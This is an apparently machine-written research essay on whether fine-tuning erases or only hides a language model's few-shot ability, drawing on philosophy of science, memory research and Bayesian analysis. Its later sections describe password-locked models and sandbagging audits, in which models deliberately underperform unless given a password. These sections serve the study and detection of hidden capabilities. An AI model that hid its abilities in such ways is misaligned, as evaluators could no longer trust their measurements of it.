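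In the small regression model from earlier, the same edit could mislead in two ways. In the hidden version, fine-tuning changed only the value matrix V, and that change is a single direction. Removing it restores the few-shot ability perfectly, but only by undoing all of the fine-tuning. In the erased version, the largest part of the change to the query-key matrix Q is the new constant q = 9. Removing that leaves the regression block at zero, so the ability doesn't return. But if the task had only one input and q were less than 1, the largest part would be the deletion of the comparison, and the edit would restore a computation that fine-tuning had erased.

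If the edit fails late in training, that is weak evidence of erasure, because the edit may have removed the wrong direction. In the small transformers, Palit and colleagues measured how closely the edit's effect on the old facts' internal states lined up with the common shift, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. At the lowest point of the collapse, the figure was 0.97 in transformers with feedforward layers and 0.75 in those without. After 1,200 steps, it had fallen to 0.49 and 0.22, respectively.

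A different edit is less open to the rewinding objection. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA often adds large directions to a weight matrix that resemble none of the original ones. In one Llama2-7B model fine-tuned on maths, they shrank the largest new direction in each matrix to 30% of its size. This removed a third of the damage to the model's predictions on pretraining text. Accuracy on maths fell by only 0.1%, so the edit didn't work by undoing the new skill. Shrinking original directions of similar size made such damage worse. But two thirds of the damage remained, and better prediction of ordinary text doesn't show that an ability has recovered.

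Restoring a model's original values doesn't always help either. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that resetting each matrix's singular values to what they were before fine-tuning had almost no effect on performance. Fine-tuning had barely changed those values, so resetting them could hardly have revealed whether an ability was hidden.

### How much is erased, and when?

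Given these results, it is more useful to ask how much of a loss is erased than whether it is erased. After 400 steps on invented people, OLMo's accuracy on the old facts had fallen by 49 points, and the edit recovered 32 of them. After 400 steps on products, accuracy had fallen by 32 points, and the edit recovered 24. If the edit itself supplied no knowledge, fine-tuning had erased at most 17 points in the first case and 8 in the second, since another method might recover more.

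The same score can also reflect different mixtures of hidden and erased loss at different times. In the simple model, accuracy on the old facts first fell to 55%, and nearly all of the loss was still hidden at that point. Accuracy then fell to 17%, and removing the shared part of the weight change brought it back to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, accuracy had risen to 55% again, but removing the shared part raised it only to 91%.

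Preventing the collapse doesn't prevent erosion. When Palit and colleagues blocked the shared direction throughout the simple model's fine-tuning, the collapse never happened, but accuracy on the old facts after 5,000 steps was 45%, compared with 51% without the block. Similarly, mixing 16 of the 128 old facts into the fine-tuning data raised the lowest accuracy on the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final accuracy only from 54% to 62%. Quick relearning from a sample of old material may therefore reveal mainly the part of a loss that all the facts share.

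You can't reliably tell which phase a model is in by counting training steps. Across five combinations of learning rate and batch size, the small transformer reached its lowest accuracy between steps 34 and 100, but each time it had learned 36% to 44% of the new facts. With 125 new people instead of 500, the low point came at 89%. Anyone testing for erasure should therefore test several saved copies of the model and report how well each had learned the new data.

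The learning rate matters as well as the length of training. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) reports that after repeated unlearning, test scores could collapse just as severely when the damage was reversible as when it was not, and that only relearning made clear which had happened. At a learning rate of 0.00003, the models' internal states changed a lot and recovered poorly, while at 0.000005 or less they changed less and the models recovered well.

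### Would few-shot ability behave the same way?

None of these experiments measured few-shot ability. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues (2025), who represented each task by a function vector built from the average activity of ten attention heads on prompts with demonstrations. After fine-tuning a model on a sequence of tasks, they subtracted the latest task's vector from its activations. In one case, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, rose from 39.5% to 49.1%. The vector came from a different task, so subtracting it is unlikely to have taught the model anything about HellaSwag. This suggests that the latest task was interfering with an ability the model still had. However, models can do HellaSwag without demonstrations, so the result may not apply to few-shot ability.

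A common shift can hide few-shot ability only if fine-tuning moves the internal states for many different prompts in the same direction. This seems plausible when the training data has only a few possible answers. The mT5 model that began answering trivia questions with "True" or "False" may have had such a shift, though nobody has measured it.

The steps that match the question to the right demonstration would also have to survive. An attention head scores demonstration i by taking the dot product of a vector a from the question and a vector b_i from the demonstration. If fine-tuning adds the same vector u to every b_i, every score changes by a·u, and the softmax cancels the change. If fine-tuning adds u to a, the scores change by u·b_i, which can differ between demonstrations and redirect the head's attention. A common shift could therefore harm few-shot ability more than a stored fact.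 In the small transformer without feedforward layers, the weights that determine what attention passes along accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine which tokens it attends to accounted for 11%. If few-shot losses have a similar source, the matching may largely survive. But in the networks where Singh and colleagues traced the loss of few-shot ability to the first layer, the heads had changed which tokens they attended to, and subtracting a common shift from the output wouldn't repair that.

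Even if the ability were only hidden, it might not return by itself. Ordinary fine-tuning usually teaches a task with some general pattern, so it resembles the products more than the invented people. The shared direction would then keep helping with the new task, so training would not tend to remove it.

Researchers could test for a common shift with the labels "foo" and "bar", giving each label each meaning equally often. They would record which of the two labels the model scores higher, even if it writes "True", after subtracting the average change in each label's score from before to after fine-tuning. Because the meanings are balanced, that average doesn't depend on which label is right in a given prompt. If the original model chose the right label 90% of the time and the fine-tuned model does so 88% of the time after this correction, nearly all of the ability would have survived. A score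 of 70% would mean that half of the original margin over guessing had survived, while the other half might be erased or hidden in a way that this subtraction can't undo.

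## Can the claim that the ability is only hidden always be saved by one more attempt?

After any failed test, the ability may still be hidden in a way the test couldn't reach. Suppose a fine-tuned model fails on new sorting tasks under 300 changed prompts. Someone who believes the suppression hypothesis can say that retraining would bring the ability back. If retraining fails too, they can say the researchers used the wrong data. Such replies are sometimes right. After RMU, rewording the questions didn't recover Zephyr-7B's biology knowledge, but retraining did. The problem, though, is that people can give this kind of reply after any failed test.

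### Why no run of failures refutes the claim

The suppression hypothesis, in its most general form, is that at least one way of eliciting the few-shot ability would work. A genuine success would confirm this, but failures can't refute it however many there are, because there are always more prompts, training sets and edits to try.

The philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, discussed claims of this form. The forum thread *Karl Popper summoning demons* quotes his example, the theory that some sequence of Latin verses makes the Devil appear if someone pronounces it in the right way at a certain time and place. The theory is verifiable in principle, since the Devil might appear, but it is untestable because a believer can blame every failure on the verses, the pronunciation or the place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives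 a shorter example, "unicorns exist". Popper rejected verifiability as the mark of science partly because it would count such statements as scientific.

Unlike the claim that an ability is hidden, the claim that it is erased can be refuted by one genuine success, because it implies that no elicitation would give the model an advantage over a never-trained control. No number of failures can prove it. Erasure is the better scientific hypothesis by Popper's standard, but that doesn't make it more likely to be true.

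The claims that the ability is hidden and that it is erased can both be tested if they are limited. The working definition of erasure is already limited to stated tests and a stated budget. The claim that some prompt will restore the ability has no such limit, so no number of failed prompts can refute it. But if the claim is that one of 300 listed prompts restores 80% accuracy, researchers can try all 300 and refute it if none works. We would still need to know how much that failure should make us doubt the wider claim.

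### Rescues that take a risk

Scientists often keep a theory after a failed prediction, and they are often right to. In the 1840s, Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling Uranus off course. They calculated where the planet should be, and in 1846 an observer found Neptune close to that position.

Imre Lakatos, who developed Popper's ideas, imagined a version of the same story in which an astronomer predicts an unseen planet and nobody finds it. The astronomer says that a cloud of dust is hiding the planet, but a satellite finds no cloud. He then says that a magnetic field disturbed the satellite's instruments, and so on. Each assumption is testable, but he never counts a failure against the theory. Lakatos called a line of research progressive if its new assumptions lead to successful new predictions, and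 degenerating if they only explain away failures.

Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, argues that a test supports a claim only if it would probably have shown the claim to be false, had it been false. In the small regression model, no change of labels could have revealed the hidden ability, because the output didn't depend on the labels. Failures with new labels, however many, would therefore not have been evidence of erasure. But surviving a test doesn't support the suppression hypothesis either, if its supporters would have explained away any result.

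A defender of the suppression hypothesis can meet both standards by saying in advance what the next test is, what result would count as success, and what they would give up if the test failed. The table compares four explanations of why a model that had lost its few-shot ability failed on a set of changed prompts.

| Explanation for the failure | Next test | What another failure would mean |
|---|---|---|
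| The model answers "True" or "False" out of habit | Compare only the scores for "foo" and "bar", after subtracting the average change in each | The habit isn't the main cause |
| A changed attention head blocks an otherwise working circuit | Switch off the changed heads | Those heads aren't the only obstacle |
| The model ignores demonstrations but could use them | Train it briefly on web text, along with a never-trained control | Any remaining ability is hard to bring back this way |
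| Some untried prompt would work | None | Nothing |

Unlike the first three explanations, the fourth could never be shown to be wrong, so it gives no reason to keep believing that the ability is there.

### The same dispute about memory

Psychologists and neuroscientists have long argued over whether someone who can't recall something has lost the memory or just can't retrieve it. Their evidence concerns memory for words and frightening places, but the dispute has the same structure as the one about few-shot ability.

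*Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words* (1966) distinguishes what a person has stored from what the person can retrieve at a given moment. Tulving and Pearlstone played lists of words to 929 high-school students. Each list named a category and then gave one, two or four words from it, such as "weapons" followed by "bomb" and "cannon". Half of each class then wrote down the words on blank lines, and the other half wrote them on answer sheets that showed the category names.

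Both halves had heard the same list in the same way, so they should have stored about the same amount. But the category names improved recall, most for the list of 48 words from 48 categories. Students given the names recalled about 35 of those words, and students without them recalled about 16.

A category name can also help someone guess, just as a prompt can supply an answer. Tulving and Pearlstone estimated the effect of guessing for the 24-word list with four words per category. Students who saw the category names wrote down 3.1 more words than the others. Guessing would have made only about 0.16 of those correct, but the students who saw the names got 1.7 more words correct than the others.

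The category names helped only by reminding students of categories they would otherwise have missed. On lists with several words per category, students recalled an average of 2.32 words from each category they remembered at all, with or without the names. More category names wouldn't have brought back the remaining words, though some other kind of cue might have. Tulving and Pearlstone also allowed that some of the words could have decayed or been erased.

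Saying that nothing is ever lost is a much bigger step. The brain surgeon Wilder Penfield electrically stimulated the brains of patients with epilepsy, and some of them reported vivid fragments of memory. He took this to mean that the brain stores all experience, an inference that Catalyst (2013), a science magazine for schools, describes as a mistake. In one survey, 48% of the American public agreed that memory is permanent. The psychologists Elizabeth and Geoffrey Loftus argued in *On the Permanence of Stored Information in the Human Brain* (1980) that some apparent recoveries are reconstructions, and that even real ones don't show that every memory survives. Similarly, recovering one model's few-shot ability wouldn't show that fine-tuning never erases such an ability.

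### When the rescue was right

The dispute about animals was harder to settle. In a typical experiment, an animal learns something, and researchers give it a drug that interferes with memory at around the same time. If the animal remembers at first but not later, one side concludes that the drug stopped the brain from storing the memory, while the other says the memory is there but the animal can't retrieve it.

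In *Unraveling the impenetrable nature of amnesia*, Nader (2006) asked researchers who attribute amnesia to failed retrieval whether anything could falsify their explanation, and those who attribute it to failed storage whether anyone can prove that a memory is absent. Elsewhere, Nader explained that he had stayed agnostic because the storage view couldn't be proven and the retrieval view couldn't be refuted. In *Retrieval failure versus memory loss in experimental amnesia*, Miller and Matzel traced at least forty years of argument partly to unclear definitions. Unclear definitions also contribute to the disagreement over whether RMU erases knowledge.

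In 2015, neuroscientists reported a more direct test. They altered mice so that cells in one part of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, would make a light-sensitive protein if they were active during learning. Blue light could then make those cells fire. The mice received a foot shock in one chamber, then an injection of either salt water or anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins.

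The next day, the drugged mice froze much less than the others in the chamber where they had been shocked, so they seemed to have lost the memory. A day later, the researchers put both groups in a different chamber and switched the blue light on and off. Both groups froze only while the light was on, and to the same degree. The following day, the drugged mice still showed amnesia in the original chamber.

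Two controls make it unlikely that the light caused fear by itself. Mice that had labelled cells but had never been shocked didn't freeze when the light came on. Mice also didn't freeze if the researchers had disrupted a neighbouring part of the hippocampus during training, which kept the memory from forming properly. This second control serves the same purpose as a never-trained model.

In the drugged mice, the labelled cells lacked the strengthened connections that many neuroscientists took to be the stored memory, so checking for those connections would have wrongly suggested that the memory was gone. But the labelled cells were still more likely to connect to labelled cells in the next region than to other cells there, and the researchers suggest that this pattern of connections holds the memory. They hadn't expected the light to work. The retrieval explanation had gone decades without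 a decisive test, and it turned out to be largely right for this drug and this kind of memory. Dismissing it just because nobody had yet found a way to bring the memory back would have been a mistake.

The experiment also drew objections. *Engram Cell Vulnerability in Neurodegeneration* points out, in discussing treatments for Alzheimer's disease, that light stimulation also changes how other neurons in the region behave, so the labelled cells may not explain the whole improvement. *Can Forgetting Be Due to Changes in Engram Cell Plasticity?* asks how the cells could have been labelled at all if the drug had stopped them from making proteins. However, the researchers had counted the labelled cells and found that their dose hadn't reduced the labelling. The same critique disputes the mechanism but agrees that the memory survived, noting that a reminder, or a second dose of such a drug just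 before the test, can also bring a memory back.

Another reason for caution is that restoring some of a language model's original layers can supply missing information, as the light did in the mice. The labels recorded which cells had been active during learning, so the light supplied information that an ordinary reminder would have had to find in the brain. But the connection between the labeled cells and fear must have survived in the brain, because the light had no such effect on mice that hadn't been shocked.

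*Silent memory engrams as the basis for retrograde amnesia* (Roy, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2018) describes these memories as silent because they survive the drug and light can trigger full recall. The effect also appears without a drug. In *Immune activation state modulates infant engram expression across development*, researchers shocked mice at 17 days old, an age from which mice normally forget such events. Light made these mice freeze at 63 days old. It did not make mice freeze if they had never been shocked. Cardiff University's *Scientists identify that memories can be lost and found* (2015) reports that, in rats, reminders alone reversed an amnesia that researchers had thought was total.

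### Can anyone show that a memory is absent?

These successes don't justify assuming that every lost memory is hidden, nor do they make a failure easier to interpret. K. Matthew Lattal and Marcelo Wood argued in 2013 that a fear response that never returns isn't proof of erasure, because the animal may instead have learned very thoroughly that the danger is over. Once an animal has stopped freezing, more of this learning can't reduce its freezing further, so two animals that behave alike may need very different amounts of prompting before the fear returns. Similarly, two fine-tuned models may both score 50% accuracy on a two-label task, even though one needs only a slight push to use its demonstrations again and the other needs a large one.

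Hardt, Wang and Nader (2009) tried to avoid this problem by designing a test in which a missing memory should produce a particular result, so that the prediction could fail. Usually, the only evidence that a memory is missing is that nothing happened, which can have many causes. In their test, anisomycin infused into part of the hippocampus impaired storage, not retrieval.

That seems to contradict the 2015 experiment, which used the same drug. But the two experiments delivered it differently and defined success differently, since only one used light to activate cells labelled during learning. A drug could also damage some of what the brain stores about an event and spare the rest. The disagreement is a reason not to treat the mouse result as conclusive about anisomycin, let alone about amnesia in general.

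Researchers could look for positive signs of erasure in language models too. The new network that Singh and colleagues trained on randomly labelled demonstrations made no progress for a long time before it improved. If a model has lost the whole circuit, its learning curve should have the same long flat stretch as a never-trained control's, followed by a similar rise. Matching the control's curve at every stage would be stronger evidence of erasure than failing to recover in 50 steps. General damage to a model's ability to learn could also produce a flat stretch, but it probably wouldn't reproduce the rest of the curve.

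People who study models have a large advantage over people who study memory. Tulving and Pearlstone gave their students a second recall test but set most of its results aside, because the first test might have changed what the students remembered. Researchers can copy a model's weights exactly and start every test from the same state. They can usually also compare the fine-tuned model with the original, as if a memory researcher still had the same mouse from before the drug.

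### How much should each failure count?

Failures can't refute the suppression hypothesis, but they can make it much less likely. Let h be the probability, before any testing, that the ability is hidden. Let m be the chance that every test would miss it if it were hidden. If an erased ability always fails the tests, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it is hidden after they have all failed:

P(hidden | all fail) = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

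Suppose h, the probability before testing that the ability is hidden, is 0.8, because earlier experiments found that many lost abilities were hidden. Five tests each have a detection power of 0.6, so each misses a hidden ability 40% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.4⁵, or about 1%. If all five find nothing, the probability that the ability is hidden falls from 80% to about 4%.

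Independence is a demanding assumption. It means that if the ability is hidden, a failure on one test doesn't make a failure on the next any more likely. Tests of the same kind rarely satisfy it, since whatever defeats one prompt may well defeat the others. A simple way to allow for this is to suppose that 10% of hidden abilities escape every test of the kind in use, while the tests work independently on the remaining 90%. For n tests,

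m = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.4ⁿ

| Tests that all fail | Probability hidden if the tests are independent | Probability hidden if 10% of hidden abilities escape them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 62% | 65% |
| 3 | 20% | 39% |
| 5 | 4% | 30% |
| 10 | 0.04% | 29% |

To see why the last column stops falling, suppose 100 fine-tuned models have all stopped using demonstrations. The ability is erased in 20 and hidden in 80, but in 8 of those 80 no prompt brings it out. Enough prompting will identify the other 72. That leaves 28 models that fail under every prompt, and the ability is hidden in 8 of them, or 29%. More prompting can't separate the 8 from the 20, because all 28 respond to prompts in the same way.

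The result depends heavily on the 10%. If half of all hidden abilities escaped the tests, the probability could never fall below 67%. Someone who wants to keep believing in the hidden ability can always choose a large enough percentage, so they should have to state it before the tests. Researchers can then compare it with how often the tests miss abilities the researchers deliberately hid.

It also helps to say how the ability might be hidden. Suppose that in 40 of the 80 hidden cases an answering habit overrides the demonstrations, in 25 fine-tuning has redirected attention, and in 15 the cause is one nobody has named. If a test that detects 90% of the habit cases finds nothing in the model, only 4 habit cases remain possible. That leaves 44 hidden cases and 20 erased ones, so the probability that the ability is hidden falls from 80% to 69%. If an equally good test for redirected attention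 also finds nothing, the probability falls to 52%.

Each failed explanation therefore removes part of the original 80%. Someone who still says 80% after both failures must have moved the lost cases into the group with unnamed causes. Lakatos's astronomer does the same when he replaces the missing planet with a cloud and remains as confident as before.

### Why variety matters more than number

In the example where no prompt can reach 10% of hidden abilities, the probability that the ability is hidden is 30% after five failed prompt tests. Five more failed prompt tests would reduce it only to 29%. Suppose that retraining on web text also has a 60% chance of detecting a hidden ability, even one that no prompt can reach. If that test failed once, the probability would fall to 15%.

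Retraining helps here because it can reveal a hidden ability when prompts fail. If whatever keeps prompts from revealing an ability also keeps retraining from doing so, the retraining test adds almost nothing, and the probability that the ability is hidden stays at about 29%. If retraining also misses half of the hidden abilities that prompts miss, no number of repetitions of both tests can bring the probability below 17%. Adding a different kind of test therefore helps only if it can find abilities the first test misses.

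Whether two tests are independent can't be judged by how different they look. After RMU was applied to Zephyr-7B, rewording the questions and reading the model's internal states both suggested that it had lost much of the biology knowledge that retraining later recovered. RMU's changes to the activations may have interfered with both tests. Anyone who treated the tests as independent would have been far too confident that the knowledge was gone. This evidence concerns facts, and nobody has measured how much different tests overlap for few-shot ability.

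### How people can protect the erasure claim too

Someone who believes that an ability is erased can avoid refutation just as easily. They can say that a successful prompt supplied the answer, that retraining taught the model the ability again, or that an edit to the weights put the missing part in. Each of these explanations is sometimes correct, and the small regression model contained an example of all three. Nader's warning about amnesia also applies, because recovered performance isn't necessarily a recovered memory. But if every recovery is explained in one of these ways, no result could show that the ability had survived.

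The remedy is again to ask what else would be true if the explanation were right. If the retraining taught the ability, it should teach it to a never-trained control about as well. In Deeb and Roger's test with invented birthdays, the control stayed close to guessing, so new learning couldn't explain the recovery. Someone who thinks the ability was erased could reply that the control is worse at learning in general. That reply is fair if they also predict that the control will be slower to learn an unrelated skill, and accept the result of that test.

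Sometimes the defender then says that the model relearned quickly only because it had kept some useful parts. This may well be true, as it was for the erased version of the regression model. But the defender can then no longer claim that the ability was fully erased, because the working definition allows no advantage over the control.

Calling recoveries new learning also has a less obvious drawback. Suppose again that there is an 80% chance the ability is hidden, and that retraining restores a hidden ability 60% of the time. The next table shows how much one retraining test should change the 80% estimate, depending on how often the same training would restore an erased ability by teaching it again.

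| How often retraining restores an erased ability | Probability hidden after the ability returns | Probability hidden after it doesn't return |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 63% |
| 50% | 83% | 76% |
| 60% | 80% | 80% |

If retraining restores an erased ability only 5% of the time, a recovery is strong evidence that the ability was hidden. Someone who thinks the ability was erased can weaken that evidence by claiming that the rate is really 50%. But a failure to recover then becomes much weaker evidence of erasure, because erased abilities would return nearly as often as hidden ones. At 60%, they would return equally often, and the result wouldn't be evidence either way. Anyone who dismisses a recovery on those grounds therefore can't use the next failed retraining as proof that the ability is gone.

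## Which tests together would justify calling a lost ability erased?

Researchers can run their tests on models whose status they already know to estimate how often the tests find a hidden ability and how often retraining creates a missing one. To call a model's few-shot ability erased, a laboratory therefore needs at least four models: the original, the fine-tuned one, a control whose ability is known to be hidden, and a never-trained control. The procedure for using them is a proposal assembled from published experiments, most of which concerned facts, exam questions or coding. Nobody appears to have run the whole procedure on few-shot ability.

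### Models known to hide the ability

For a control model whose abilities are known to be hidden, researchers usually use a password-locked model, which imitates a weaker model unless the prompt contains the password. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* tests several ways to bring out the locked abilities without the password.

| Method | What it recovered |
|---|---|
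| Training on correct answers to tasks with long answers, such as coding and maths | Most of the hidden performance, often from a single example |
| Training on correct answers to MMLU's multiple-choice questions | Most of it, but only with a few hundred examples |
| Training on answers from a mediocre model | More than that model's own level, but often far less than the password did |
| Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers without showing any | Most of it on two coding tasks, if the locked model's visible answers were good enough to start from |
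| Training on a subject outside the locked ones | Little |

*Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) reports that Mallen and colleagues recovered almost all the hidden performance by fine-tuning on a weak model's annotated work and then using reinforcement learning with the weak model as the judge.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, made the test harder by adding an opponent. One team trained five models, two with locks and three harmless ones with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had to pick out the locked ones. It classified one of the five models correctly using prompts and probes, and two when it could also train the models. Yet training on a single correct answer to a question from the locked test restored full performance in every locked model. The same training sometimes raised the harmless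 models' scores too, so a rise alone didn't show that a lock had hidden an ability.

The second team also tried training on tests where the models weren't underperforming, but this neither unlocked the models nor revealed that they were locked. Retraining on demonstrations of other tasks is the natural way to test for hidden few-shot ability without teaching the test task, so a laboratory has to check whether this kind of retraining finds hidden abilities.

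Taylor and colleagues required each locked model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with the password on at least one test, and to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level on 100 questions. McNemar's test uses only the questions where the two conditions give different results. If the model gets 15 questions right only with the password and 5 right only without it, the difference is 10 points, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time, so the model passes. If the counts are 20 and 10, the difference is still 10 points, but chance would produce such a split about 10% of the time, so the model fails. The password also must not contain any hint about how to do the task.

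Neither study locked few-shot ability. The MMLU lock came closest, since its prompts contained one correct demonstration and the model learned to answer badly despite it, but it hid knowledge of exam subjects. To hide few-shot ability, a laboratory could train the original model on prompts whose demonstrations use invented labels. The training answers would follow the demonstrations when the prompt included the password, and would otherwise come from a small model that can't use demonstrations. The answers would come from a real model because Taylor and colleagues found locks harder to detect when they imitated a real weaker model. The laboratory should leave some kinds of task out of this training so that it can check that the lock and the password both work on new ones.

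The locked ability should also be one the model gained in pretraining. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied unlearning in models that take both pictures and text. Knowledge of invented people and landmarks, which the researchers had added by fine-tuning, mostly vanished within one pass of unlearning, while knowledge of real ones faded much more slowly. This evidence is about facts, but an ability taught by fine-tuning and then hidden might also respond differently from one gained in pretraining.

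### One locked model is not enough

A set of tests that finds the ability in the only locked model available could still have a detection power as low as 5%, because tests that weak would succeed once in twenty tries. Ten successes on ten independent controls would put the 95% lower bound on detection power at 74%. *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (2026) describes a panel of 48 models, made from three open models whose abilities were hidden in four ways: an instruction to answer badly, a password lock, a lock made by reinforcement learning, and a password lock with further training that pushes the internal activations away from their earlier values whenever the password is missing. Each trained lock has five versions per open model, made with different random seeds.

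Success on 48 independent models would raise the lower bound to 94%. But five versions of the same lock may well behave alike, and if they do, the panel counts as only 12 independent models and the bound is 78%. A laboratory with a limited budget should therefore add different locks before adding more seeds.

All these locks may be easier to undo than the effects of ordinary fine-tuning. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* reports an earlier finding that fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data removes most behaviours that researchers train into such models. If the lock is one of those behaviours, nearly any retraining will open it, so opening it is little evidence that a test can recover an ability hidden more firmly. The same work uses a training method meant to make the lock survive later fine-tuning. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked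 Models*, small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as those locked afterwards. Both of these harder kinds of lock belong in the panel.

### Models that never learned

For facts, researchers can make a never-trained control by leaving the facts out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some on data filtered to remove documents about dangerous biology. The stricter filter dropped any document with two or more terms from a list, about 8% of the pretraining documents. The filtered models were about as good as the unfiltered one at everything else the researchers tested.

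They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on 305 million tokens of relevant papers over 10,000 steps, four times over with two kinds of fine-tuning, but the models remained resistant throughout. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text also left their scores on dangerous biology unchanged, while it quickly reversed the effect of a method that suppresses such knowledge after pretraining. A good pair of controls should show this contrast, with the same training restoring knowledge that was only suppressed but not knowledge the model never learned.

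O'Brien and colleagues also found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the four-option biology test they started from, so a model that knows no biology could beat guessing by 21 points. This is a good reason to compare a fine-tuned model with a control rather than with the 25% expected from guessing.

But these filtered models can't be the never-trained control for few-shot ability. Although they lack certain facts, they made good use of a passage containing the answer when the prompt included one. They are useful instead for checking whether a test of lost knowledge works.

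### Leaving few-shot ability out

Since few-shot ability has no obvious documents to filter out, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, looked for its source in ordinary text. They suspected pairs of phrases in the same passage that follow a similar template, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, they trained a small model for one step on the earlier phrase and measured how much better it then predicted the last word of the later one:

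strength = log p(last word, after the step) − log p(last word, before it)

A large value means that learning one phrase helps with the other, much as a demonstration helps with a question. In the pairs with the largest values, the researchers replaced the last word of the later phrase with a random word, then continued training GPT-2 models on the altered text. Few-shot accuracy above guessing fell by 51% on average, compared with about 2% when they replaced the same number of words at random. The models could still learn the tasks through fine-tuning as well as before, so the loss was fairly specific to learning from demonstrations.

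This is the closest thing to a filter for few-shot ability, but it falls well short of a never-trained control. The largest model still beat guessing by 24.0 points, compared with 38.7 on clean text. Worse, Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to pretrain from scratch, so their models had the ability first and then lost some of it. The missing part may only be hidden, so a laboratory that used such a model as a control would be assuming an answer to the question it was trying to settle.

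Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained models with a billion weights from scratch. They did not train the models to predict any word that could have been predicted by copying what followed the same pair of words earlier in the passage, which excluded 31.7% of the text. Compared with ordinary training, the ability to repeat random sequences fell by 66%, but average accuracy fell only from 20.6% to 19.5% on 34 few-shot tasks whose answers the model has to supply itself. One such task is naming Cairo for Egypt after being shown Greece with Athens and China with Beijing. Taking away the most obvious reason to learn from the prompt therefore left much of few-shot ability in place, though these tasks depend partly on knowing the facts, and the main comparison rests on one training run of each kind.

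*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) offers a more precise method, which filters single tokens rather than whole documents. The researchers used it to keep medical knowledge out of a model while preserving its knowledge of biology. A similar filter might remove parallel phrases from pretraining data. But these phrases are very common in normal writing, and a model trained without them might fail to learn grammar, lists and tables along with few-shot ability.

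A network with random weights isn't an acceptable substitute, because it would exaggerate the fine-tuned model's savings. General language training speeds up learning even for concepts absent from the training text. In *Nothing from Something* (2026), a GPT-2-sized model pretrained on text filtered to leave out the concept of zero learned to handle zero from fewer examples than an untrained model of the same size.

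Small transformers offer clean controls, such as Singh and colleagues' networks that never learned to follow new labels. A laboratory could run its whole procedure on such networks first, and if the verdict is wrong there, the procedure shouldn't be trusted on anything larger. A correct verdict would show that the reasoning works when a couple of layers are enough for the task. It wouldn't show how likely the procedure is to detect a hidden ability in a large model, which may have several ways of using demonstrations and many more places where one could be hidden.

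For a large model, the practical choice is to compare the fine-tuned model with two imperfect controls, one that may be too weak and one that may be too strong. The first could be a model of the same design pretrained from scratch on text without parallel phrases, which is likely to be worse at language. If the fine-tuned model does no better than this control, little of the ability can be left. The second could be the original model after further training on text with the parallel phrases disrupted, as in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This control is good at language but may retain some hidden ability. If the fine-tuned model beats it, some of the ability remains. If the fine-tuned model beats only the first control, the comparison doesn't settle whether the ability was erased.

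### A procedure

1. The laboratory writes down the kinds of task, the number of demonstrations, the tests, the budget and the margin before it runs anything. The tasks should be ones that models can't do without demonstrations, and the original model's score has to show that there was an ability to lose.
2. It builds the controls and checks them. The known-hidden models must do much better with the password, and the never-trained ones must gain nothing from demonstrations.
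3. It runs every test on the known-hidden models and records how much effort each one took. The budget for the fine-tuned model should be well above the largest amount that any of them needed, perhaps ten times as much.
4. It runs the same tests on every model: the same list of prompt changes, the same retraining data, and probes fitted in the same way. The retraining should include both web text and demonstrations of other tasks.
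5. It scores each model on fresh questions, as many as it planned, and stops when the budget is spent. Adding questions until the result looks right would make a false verdict much more likely.

Treating models equally can require different settings for each. Chew and colleagues compared two unlearning methods, RMU and KL Min, on the same model. With a learning rate of 0.00001, RMU was clearly better and KL Min seemed to do nothing, but with 0.00005, KL Min was much better. Anyone who had tried only one of these rates would have confidently drawn a conclusion that the other rate would have reversed.

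The same accident could determine whether we call an ability erased, which is another reason to search over learning rates and training lengths separately for each model. The final score should exclude the tasks used in that search.

Another result in the same work shows why testing in one format is not enough. After RMU, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on classification questions fell from 88.8% to 2.5% when the questions showed the concepts targeted for removal in pictures, but only from 86.3% to 83.9% when they named the same concepts in words. This experiment tested knowledge of concepts, not few-shot ability, but a lab that tested few-shot ability only on sorting reviews could be misled in the same way.

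Here is how a clear result might look, with invented scores on two-label tasks where guessing gives 50%.

| Test | Original | Known-hidden control | Fine-tuned model | Never-trained control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 90 | 51 | 50 | 50 |
| Best changed prompt | 91 | 78 | 51 | 50 |
| After training on web text | 90 | 84 | 51 | 50 |
| After training on demonstrations of other tasks | 91 | 89 | 56 | 55 |

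The known-hidden control initially performs like the fine-tuned model, then recovers under all three elicitation attempts. The fine-tuned model never scores more than a point above the never-trained control. The fine-tuned model's rise to 56% in the last row would look like a partial recovery if nobody had trained that control as well.

### How many questions?

A one-point lead in a table like this could easily be chance. Suppose the laboratory will accept a true advantage of less than 3 points as negligible. If the true advantage is 3 points, it wants at most a 5% chance of calling the ability erased. If there is no advantage at all, it wants an 80% chance of being able to say so. With accuracy near 50%, the number of independent questions for each model is

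n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 3,440

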